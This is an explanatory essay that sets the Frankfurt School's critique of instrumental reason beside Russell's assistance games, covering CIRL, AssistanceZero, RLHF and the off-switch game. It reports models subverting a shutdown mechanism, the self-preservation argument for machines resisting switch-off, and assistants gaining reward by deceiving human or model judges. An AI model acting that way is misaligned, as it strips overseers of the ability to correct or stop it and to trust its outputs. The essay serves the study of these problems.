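# Assistance games and the critique of instrumental reason

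## What is the critique of instrumental reason, and how does it apply to a maximizing machine?

The critique of instrumental reason is an argument in twentieth-century social philosophy about what modern societies count as rational. Instrumental reason is reasoning about how to achieve an end effectively, without examining the end itself. An engineer working out the cheapest way to build a bridge is reasoning instrumentally, and so is a general working out the easiest way to destroy one. The critics accept that people need such reasoning, but they object that it now passes for the whole of reason, so that people no longer know how to argue about whether the bridge, or the war, is worth having.

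The argument comes mainly from the Frankfurt School, a loose group of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute for Social Research. The institute opened in Frankfurt in the 1920s and went into exile after the Nazis closed it in 1933. Max Horkheimer directed it, and Theodor Adorno became his closest collaborator. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), once Adorno's assistant, later rebuilt the argument on a theory of language.

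Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues proposed assistance games as a mathematical framework for machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. Whether such a machine escapes the older critique of instrumental reason depends on what the critics alleged and on what computer scientists mean by a rational machine.

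### Means and ends in Weber and Horkheimer

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), the English translation of a posthumous work, Weber sorted social action into four types, two of which he called rational. A person acts with purposive rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) when she chooses by weighing her ends, the means to them and the side effects against one another. She acts with value rationality when she does something because she thinks it right in itself, regardless of the consequences, like a pacifist who refuses to enlist although her refusal will not shorten the war. The other two types are action from habit and action from emotion.

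Weber's purposive actor may drop a goal if pursuing it would require too great a sacrifice, so later caricatures exaggerate how blindly she acts. But Weber saw no way for reason to settle a conflict between ultimate values. He noted that an actor can avoid the conflict by taking her wants as given, ranking them by urgency and satisfying them in that order as far as her means allow. He identified the economists' principle of marginal utility as the formal version of this procedure.

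Weber also thought that means-end reasoning was taking over modern life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), he expected this to bring a loss of freedom inside the "iron cage" of bureaucracy and a loss of meaning as the world became disenchanted. Horkheimer adopted this diagnosis and used it to criticize Weber, who he thought had given up on any rationality that could distinguish one end from another.

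Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, distinguished subjective from objective reason. Subjective reason is the individual mind's ability to classify, infer, deduce, and fit procedures to purposes that the reasoner more or less takes for granted. If the reasoner considers those purposes at all, it is only to judge whether they serve the survival or advantage of a person or group. Objective reason is an order that philosophers from Plato to the German idealists believed they could find in the world, both in nature and in the relations between people. They judged a life reasonable to the degree that it fitted this order. They also recognized means-end thinking, but as only one part of reason.

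On the subjective view, calling a thing reasonable means that it is good for something else. Two aims can be compared only if both serve a third, which makes them means rather than ends. Horkheimer applied this to politics. If a powerful group finds dictatorship useful and has a real chance of setting one up, the only objection available on the subjective view is the risk to the group's own interests. He gave the philosopher Bertrand Russell (not the computer scientist) as an example of someone who could not accept this result. Horkheimer admired Russell's inconsistency in denying that ethical judgements could be true while still seeing horrible things as horrible.

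His alternative is the weak point. He admitted that talk of a greatest good sounds mythological to modern people, and he gave no procedure by which two people who disagree about ends might reason their way to agreement. His diagnosis could still be right, since a person can notice that people have stopped arguing about ends without knowing how to conduct such an argument.

### Calculation, domination and agreement

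Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile during the Second World War. They asked why humanity, despite all its science, was sinking into barbarism. They used "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought that aims to free people from fear by making them masters of nature, and they found it already present in Greek myth.

Their opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, argues that number became the model of knowledge and that the same equations came to govern science, law and trade. In a market, for example, a coat and a day's labour have little in common until each has a price, and then anyone can exchange one for the other. Whatever cannot be expressed in numbers begins to look unreal, or at best like a subject for poetry.

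The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* reconstructs how Horkheimer and Adorno link calculation to instrumental reason. They equate formal reasoning with the drive to make nature calculable, and they treat what is calculable as what is useful. The entry allows that a reader might question the link, and there is good reason to, since a number theorist calculates all day without wanting to use anything. The claim is more plausible for institutions, where a common scale lets an official trade one thing against another and whoever sets the scale has largely decided the trade.

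The essay's other theme is domination, which it illustrates best with Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus has to sail past them, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax to keep them working and has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen without acting on what he hears. He thereby controls the danger, his crew and himself. Horkheimer and Adorno read the story as an allegory of civilization, in which people who learn to control nature learn in the same process to control other people and their own desires.

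Habermas moved the argument from mastery over nature to dealings between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out the types of action he distinguished. Instrumental action selects the best means to an end. Strategic action is its social form, in which the actor tries to influence other people to get the result she wants. In communicative action, the participants coordinate by reaching an understanding, and each makes claims that the others may accept, or reject as untrue, inappropriate, or insincere.

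A doctor who wants a patient to start a course of drugs can choose the statistic most likely to frighten him, or she can give the reasons that persuaded her and leave him free to find them unconvincing. She might even use the same words in both cases. The difference is whether she accepts his refusal as an answer or treats it as an obstacle to overcome.

Habermas tended to assume that strategic actors are selfish and calculate alone, but several critics replied that acting strategically implies neither. Most commentators also think he failed to prove that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. The distinction between strategic and communicative action is easier to defend than his arguments for it. The point about selfishness matters for machines because a machine with no interests of its own cannot be selfish, but it could still treat everything people say and do as data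 for predicting and steering them.

### The four charges

None of these authors drew up a numbered indictment. Their texts nevertheless support four separate charges against instrumental reason.

1. *It is silent about ends.* Subjective reason, Horkheimer wrote, "attaches little importance to the question whether the purposes as such are reasonable".
2. *It reduces value to quantity.* For the Enlightenment, according to *The Concept of Enlightenment*, "anything which cannot be resolved into numbers, and ultimately into one, is illusion".
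3. *It treats people as things to predict and manage.* The same essay compares enlightened knowledge of things to a dictator's knowledge of human beings: "He knows them to the extent that he can manipulate them." Habermas's account of strategic action makes the charge more precise, because it locates the fault in the attitude that one speaker takes to another.
4. *It takes existing wants as given.* Once democracy loses its foundation in reason, Horkheimer argued, it rests on the "so-called interests of the people", which economic forces shape. In their chapter on the culture industry, Adorno and Horkheimer described a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need": producers justify standardized goods by pointing to needs that the system of production has itself helped to create. Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, later called such wants false needs.

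One of these charges can apply when another does not. A planner might see that advertising has manufactured her clients' wants, and so escape the last charge, yet still manipulate those clients without scruple.

### Reason itself, or reason in one kind of society?

Readers of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* disagree about what it condemns, and its preface contains support for both sides. Horkheimer and Adorno insist that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightenment thinking. They also write that the concept of such thinking already contains the germ of its own regression, and that rationality has tended toward self-destruction from the beginning. Yet they promise a "positive concept of enlightenment", free of blind domination.

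Habermas read the darker passages literally and accused his former teachers of a critique so total that it left them no rational basis for criticism. *Redeeming Reason*, a 1998 essay from the Institute for Social Ecology, argues that this reading reverses the book's argument. It holds that the domination of some people by others came first and deformed reason, and that a society without domination could restore it. The essay draws on passages in *Eclipse of Reason* that trace a world of mere means to the historical development of production. It also quotes Adorno's remark that the excess of rationality people complain about is a lack of it, since the means have multiplied at the expense of a rational human order.

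The social reading fits the authors' stated purpose better, and *The Concept of Enlightenment* says that "the fault lies in a social context which induces blindness". But this reading does not account for the phrase "from the first", and the 1998 essay admits that the book contradicts itself on crucial questions.

If the critique is that calculating reason is itself corrupt, then every calculating machine is corrupt too, and there is no point in testing whether a better design would help. If the fault lies in particular social arrangements, a better design might answer some of the charges, and that can be tested, though it would still matter who owned the machine and what they used it for.

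### From Weizenbaum to the standard model

The phrase "instrumental reason" entered the debate on computing in 1976, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences back into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists began to talk of automated treatment. In the book's chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason", he quoted Horkheimer's lament that justice, equality, happiness and tolerance had lost their roots in reason.

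Weizenbaum's argument relied on a distinction between deciding and choosing. A programmer can reduce deciding to computation, but choosing takes judgement, which he thought grew out of a human life. He concluded that people ought not to hand some tasks to computers, even if computers could perform them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the book moralistic and incoherent in his review. Weizenbaum was mostly attacking the uses of computers and the outlook of people who worked with them, but the critique of instrumental reason applies more exactly to the definition of rationality on which artificial intelligence relies.

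Russell (*If We Succeed*, 2022) calls that definition the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. For example, a route planner minimizes travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximizes its expected total reward. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI, among control theorists who minimize a cost function and economists who maximize welfare.

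The general form uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine compares actions by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Suppose a program books travel for someone with a job interview. The bus is cheap and has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. The train is expensive but certain to arrive on time. The program's designers assign 10 to arriving on time by bus, 8 to arriving on time by train, and 0 to arriving late.

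- Bus: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Train: 1 × 8 = 8

With lateness set at 0, the program books the bus. If the traveller badly needs the job and the designers set lateness at −30 instead, the bus scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, and the program books the train. The arithmetic is correct both times, but it has no bearing on whether lateness should score 0 or −30, or on whether the job is worth having.

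The theory has a respectable defence. As Russell recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Utility numbers therefore represent an ordering of preferences, including preferences among gambles, and need not measure money, pleasure or any other single thing. This somewhat weakens the charge about quantity, but it doesn't answer the charge that the theory fails to evaluate ends, because a torturer's preferences can also meet the conditions.

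### Where the two accounts meet

Russell traces his field's idea of rationality to a line of Aristotle's: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." He takes this to mean that an action is intelligent if it can be expected to achieve the agent's objectives. He then follows the idea through Antoine Arnauld, who in 1662 proposed maximizing the expected value of outcomes, and Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with utility as the measure of value.

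Horkheimer's description of subjective reason reads like a summary of this lineage. He called subjective reason "the ability to calculate probabilities" and thereby to match means to a given end. In a wartime essay, *End of Reason*, he had already described the prevailing idea of reason as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends". Russell cites neither Weber nor the Frankfurt School in *If We Succeed*, so the parallel is a reconstruction, but it is close because each side independently identified matching means to a given end as the core of the modern concept of reason.

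Horkheimer and Russell differ over Aristotle. Horkheimer placed him among the philosophers of objective reason, with good reason, because the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from which Russell takes his quotation, opens with an inquiry into the highest good. Aristotle's remark describes deliberation, which is one thing reason does. Horkheimer deplored turning that description into a definition of rationality as a whole.

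Russell gives an example that fits Horkheimer and Adorno's charge about managing people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that an algorithm that selects social media content to maximize clicks over the long run will learn to manipulate users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Russell, by contrast, thinks the standard model fails because people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine will pursue the wrong ones. He calls the underlying definition of intelligence perfectly reasonable for human beings, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and thinks the mistake was to apply it to machines. Horkheimer's complaint was already about human beings, and it would still apply even if a flawless statement of everyone's objectives satisfied Russell's demand.

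Russell's remedy, which he states as three principles, is to make the machine pursue human preferences without assuming that it knows them. Suppose the travel program gives equal odds to two hypotheses about its user, that lateness is worth 0 to her or that it is worth −30. If it can learn nothing more, it may as well use the average, −15. The bus then scores 7.5 and the train 8, so it books the train. Russell concedes that, in general, uncertainty about the objective averages out when it cannot be resolved, leaving an ordinary problem with a definite objective.

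He adds that the averaging is no longer valid once further evidence can arrive. Suppose the program can ask the user without any loss of score, and she answers truthfully. Half the time it will learn that the bus is better and score 9, and half the time that the train is better and score 8. Asking therefore scores 8.5 on average, against 8 for booking the train straight away, so the program asks. A defender of Russell can say that the end now comes from the person, during the exchange, and that the machine has to wait for her. A follower of Horkheimer can answer that the machine asks because asking has the highest score. He could also cite *The Concept of Enlightenment*, which remarks that once mathematicians have turned the unknown into an x, they treat it as an old acquaintance before they have worked out its value. The program had likewise reduced the user's possible attitudes to two numbers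 and a probability before she answered.

Both descriptions fit the same calculation. Does uncertainty about the end change the kind of reasoning, or only its input?

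## What does Russell propose, and how does an assistance game work?

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for designing machines. The assistance game, which he and his colleagues defined in 2016, expresses the same ideas mathematically. The mathematical version shows which part of the machine's objective is uncertain and which part is fixed.

### The three principles

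According to Quanta Magazine, Russell was on the Paris metro in 2014, on his way to a choir rehearsal, when he had the idea that the purpose of AI was in some sense the "aggregate quality of human experience". A machine would need some way to learn what that was. A few months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he connected this problem with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique he had developed in 1998. An ordinary reinforcement learning system is given a reward function, which scores what happens, and works out how to behave, whereas an IRL system starts from behaviour and infers which reward function the behaviour appears to maximise.

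The first principle reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." On the metro, Russell had a view about what matters, but the principle drops the word "experience" and leaves that question to people's preferences. He uses "preferences" broadly, for a person's ranking of whole futures and of gambles between them, so the term covers a wish to stay independent as well as a wish for coffee.

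In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview about the book, Russell compares this principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. He thinks this law is unnecessary, because people who benefit from a machine already want it in working order. He responds similarly to the fear that helpful machines will weaken human autonomy. People don't want to become feeble, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough.

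The next principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Russell argues that a machine with a known objective would disregard objections. In a passage quoted in AI and Faith's review of the book, he says such a machine ignores people who scream that it is about to destroy the world, "because those are just words". The review also quotes him explaining that the standard model worked for so long because the machines were weak, so people could usually switch them off, correct the objective and try again. He told 80,000 Hours that some common kinds of reinforcement learning system don't contain a representation of their objective. The reward signal shapes them from outside, and they have no way to check whether the objective was right.

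The last principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. For Russell, behaviour includes commands, permissions, inaction, the things people make and the institutions they live in. In his example of how to infer preferences from behaviour, an onlooker sees a woman at a cash machine and assumes she is withdrawing money. If she steps back and repeats the whole process, he becomes unsure, and if he then notices a film camera, he concludes that she is acting. Russell proposes that a machine make such inferences using probabilities, starting from what books and novels reveal about people in general and refining the picture for each individual. How far behaviour can reveal preferences is disputed.

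### The parts of the game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two faults in using plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for this purpose. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot the single, permanent objective of maximizing her reward. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. But someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, and the robot may ask what a button does.

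They therefore modelled the situation as a game with two players, a human (H) and a robot (R). It has these parts:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world. In a kitchen, a state might record where the cups are and whether the kettle is full.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
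- Θ, the set of possible preference parameters. One member of the set, θ, describes what this person wants. She observes it, the robot does not, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- *R*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function. It yields one number per step, and that number is the payoff of both players.
- *P*₀(s₀, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences. Both players know it.
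- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

Chance draws the starting state and θ from the prior. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and move to the next state. The robot knows the formula for the reward but lacks θ, and its choices can depend only on the states and actions it has observed. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies is the one that maximizes the expected total

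E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The robot's only uncertainty about ends is the value of θ. The instruction to maximize *R* is fixed from the start. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compare the human and the robot to an employer and an employee. Economists describe the employee as having desires of his own, but the robot has none, so in this model it can go wrong only through ignorance. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This treats the question of ends as a missing fact about a particular person. Horkheimer thought people had lost the ability to reason about their ends, and supplying the missing fact would not restore it.

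The basic game also assumes that θ exists and that the person knows it. Russell points to later versions with people who make mistakes, people who don't know their own preferences, and several people or robots.

### One observation, step by step

Computer scientists call the robot's probabilities for the possible values of θ its belief. Suppose a household robot sees a desk covered in old papers. Its prior gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the owner wants the desk clear and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she is keeping the papers for a reason. The robot then sees her drop one letter from the pile into the bin. She would do that with probability 0.9 if she wants the desk clear and 0.3 if she is keeping the papers.

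Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of what the robot saw:

- Wants it clear: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Keeping the papers: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The two products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that sum gives a posterior of 0.75 and 0.25.

Suppose throwing out the whole pile is worth 10 to her under the first hypothesis and −6 under the second. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 before the observation and 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6 after it.

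So far the robot has only revised two probabilities and recomputed an average. It starts maximizing when it compares that average with the alternatives. If it could instead stack the papers neatly, which is worth 3 to her either way, it would have done so before the observation, because 3 is more than 2. Afterwards it would throw them out, because 6 is more than 3.

The robot also decides whether to watch her by maximizing expected value. If she had left the letter alone, which had a probability of 0.1 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under the other, the posterior probabilities would have been 0.125 and 0.875. Throwing out the pile would then have been worth −4, so the robot would have stacked it. Before she acts, the robot can calculate that waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, compared with 3 for stacking at once. It therefore waits, for the same reason that the travel program asked its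 user a question.

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 come from a model of how people act, usually one in which people tend to choose what is better for them. So the robot also models its owner as a maximizer, though a fallible one.

The designers' choice of prior can limit what the robot learns. If they had given the second hypothesis a probability of 0, nothing the owner did could have raised it, since 0 times anything is 0. Russell therefore places conditions on the prior for one of the framework's basic results, that a robot solving an assistance game leaves the person no worse off on average than having no robot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists other results. An uncertain robot has an incentive to let people switch it off, tends to leave alone features of the world whose value it doesn't know, and will take actions that widen a person's options even when it knows nothing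 about her preferences.

### One planner in place of two

Planning for two players with different information is generally very hard. Each has to allow for everything the other might privately have seen, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the person has only one secret, θ, which she learns at the start, and both players see everything that happens after that.

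Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used this to prove that a single planner can take the place of the two players. This planner, a coordinator, sees only what both players see. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule covering every possible θ, such as "if you want the desk clear, bin the letter; if you are keeping the papers, leave it". The person acts on the part of the rule that fits her own θ, and the coordinator updates the belief about θ from what she did. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form for planning by one agent that can't see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief, so planning requires no record of the person's past actions beyond the probabilities the robot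 now assigns to the values of θ.

The problem remains difficult because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. With ten possible values of θ and three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for the person at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Its method finds equally good solutions and no longer requires her to be perfectly rational.

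The coordinator is a fiction. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a policy. The calculation gives the best result the two could achieve if they agreed on everything beforehand.

### Why the person gains by teaching

In standard IRL, the person does what is best for her, and the robot infers what she values from what she does. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that she can sometimes do better by acting differently, using an example about office supplies. A person wants paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, on its own, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

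A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she acts only for immediate reward, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 at first, which is 0.02 less. But the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which brings her total to 51, about 4 more than if she had made two staples.

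The same sum shows who should do this. Making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each gives 51, so for people who lean towards staples, one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, for people who lean towards paperclips, it is better when θ is below 51/92. Only about one person in nine falls between the two, and none of them gains more than 5. The theorem is only that such cases exist, but in practice it means that a robot that assumes people are acting as if it weren't learning from them will misread anyone who has worked out how it learns.

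The effect was larger in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas, and the robot then had to navigate on its own from a random starting point. An "expert" went straight to the best square and stayed there, which taught the robot little beyond that square's location. A "teacher" also visited another rewarding area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots did better on every measure after watching the teacher. They learned best when they were set to expect a moderate number of mistakes from the person, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and many different preferences would lead to the same perfect route if the robot expects perfection.

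So the players in an assistance game share information through actions that each chooses for their effect on the other. In Habermas's vocabulary, this looks more like strategic than communicative action, even though the players want the same thing. The person chooses a signal for the response it will produce and gives no reason that the robot could accept or reject. This is an interpretation, since the paper does not discuss Habermas.

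### Building houses with AssistanceZero

For years researchers tested assistance games only on problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person has the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The plan is θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1 and each mistake scores −1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

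The researchers first paired PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated person. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses about an unknown house were mostly wrong and it mainly learned that touching blocks loses points. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a further training signal for correct placements, and its share of the house rose to about 7 per cent. But they warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work has a reason to stop the person from doing any. This is a small example of the charge about managing people, and it arises because the reward leaves out the person's contribution.

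AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the person's next move. The search then uses both predictions to compare the assistant's options. With the same simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house. The pair finished more of the house than the partner did alone, and the partner took 158 building actions instead of 200.

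The researchers needed a better simulated person to train an assistant for real people, so they recorded five people building houses. Models that treated the builder as a nearly perfect maximizer predicted the recorded moves badly and built much faster than people do. The best assistants were trained with a model that imitated the recordings and added a little planning.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants, trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One predicted the person's next move and made it for her when confident, like autocomplete. The other was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate an expert human helper. When helping a simulated person, neither built more than about 3 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and saved the person about 65 actions.

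In a study, sixteen people also each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were especially impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

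The study had only sixteen participants, though the gap between the two machines was wide. A more important limit for the critique of instrumental reason is that the participants had the plan on their screens, so the study tested whether a machine can discover a definite end that someone already has. If a participant had been unsure what sort of house she wanted, or whether she wanted one at all, the machine would have had no plan to infer.

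### Shared codes and correctable robots

Two papers from July 2026 consider players who don't already understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds without a common language. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both see the reward. If she could communicate only by pressing a red or a green button, they would have to work out together which button means tea.

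The difficulty is the number of possible conventions, or pairs of rules, which reaches 10³⁰ with 20 possible preferences and ten actions for each player. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of rules would have earned in hindsight. The total shortfall from this level grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players share a code in advance, the bound on the total shortfall improves to roughly √T. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

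The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who has to run her own learning algorithm that recalculates a joint plan every round. Her preferences may also change, but not because of the interaction. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences react to the assistant's actions.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can become impossible to correct just by misreading people. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person wants the other shape, not the L, but the robot treats the L as three times as likely to be her goal. With two blocks in place, she can put the next one on top or at the side. Either move makes sense for an L, but only the side makes sense for the other shape.

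She puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes she is acting as if she were alone. It gives that move a probability of 1 if she wants the other shape and 0.5 if she wants an L, so its belief in the other shape rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. That is still less than half, so the robot finishes the L, as it would have if she had put the block on top. No move gets her the shape she wants, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

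The alternative is a robot that assumes she knows how it will interpret her. It reasons that if she wanted an L, she would put the block on top, which could only mean an L, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games in which this reasoning reveals the person's goal in a single step and gives an optimal solution to the whole game. They acknowledge earlier work suggesting that such a robot may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people are trying to teach. They reply that even when the assumption is wrong, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over it. In their example, then, the person's power to correct the robot depends on what it assumes about her, and she has no say in that assumption.

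### The comparison with training on human feedback

Developers usually train language-model assistants differently. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank answers, developers fit a single reward model to those rankings, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

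Laidlaw and colleagues object that RLHF rewards an assistant for approval. If the people ranking its answers can be fooled, the assistant can gain reward by fooling them, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on what the person actually wanted. They also argue that judging one answer at a time discourages clarifying questions, because a question earns little reward by itself even when it would improve the rest of the conversation. Both points are plausible, but Laidlaw and colleagues advocate assistance games, and their Minecraft experiments did not include a full RLHF system because, they say, judges would have struggled to rank single moves, such as a step to the left against a step up.

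Their plan for applying assistance games to language models also shows how hard it is to stop relying on approval. Chat messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would replace θ. One language model would play the user, and another, which has read the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by deceiving the simulated user, but it could still gain by deceiving the judge, since the "true" reward is now another model's opinion. In Minecraft the researchers avoided this problem because they had the plan of the house and could count the blocks.

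An assistant may ask clarifying questions only because it has learned that they tend to follow vague requests, without representing any uncertainty about its user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes that uncertainty explicit. It presents REVOIR, a method for agents built on language models, and defines a "conversational assistance game" in which θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The agent plans with an internal model of the user. The researchers deliberately made this model different from the simulated users in their tests, because no real assistant has a perfect model of its user.

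The reward in this game is the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for the actions that she and the agent take. It therefore measures her time and attention on the same scale as the task. For the robot at the desk, waiting to see what the owner did with the letter was worth 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. If it could learn exactly as much by asking her, but the penalty for interrupting her was more than 1.8, it should stack the papers without asking.

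## Why would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

Robots in assistance games watch people and ask them questions when the information is worth more than the delay. Russell applies the same reasoning to the off-switch in his best-known argument for uncertain machines.

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might control thinking machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why this might fail. A machine can rarely achieve its goal while it is off, so a capable one has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is instrumental reason because the machine protects itself only as a means to a goal that somebody else gave it.

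Some language models already behave in a way that fits the argument. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model working through three tasks was warned that moving on to the next one would shut it down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This doesn't show that they were maximizing anything, since, as *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out, nothing in the design of such models obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility.

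*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several proposed ways to keep a machine from resisting shutdown. Designers could make the machine indifferent to shutdown, prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off, so that it switches itself off as soon as it can do harm. Russell and his colleagues chose to leave the machine unsure of what people want.

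### The three moves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action *a* that is worth *U*ₐ to a person. She knows whether she would welcome the action, but she can't write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over *U*ₐ. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting her, for instance by disabling its off-switch. It can defer, proposing the action and waiting while she approves it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her.

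| Robot's move | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | *U*ₐ |
| Act | *U*ₐ | *U*ₐ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are hers, and because this is an assistance game they are also the robot's. Let π(*U*ₐ) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth *U*ₐ to her. The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(*U*ₐ) *U*ₐ] − max{E[*U*ₐ], 0}.

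The first term is the expected value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The robot defers if Δ is positive.

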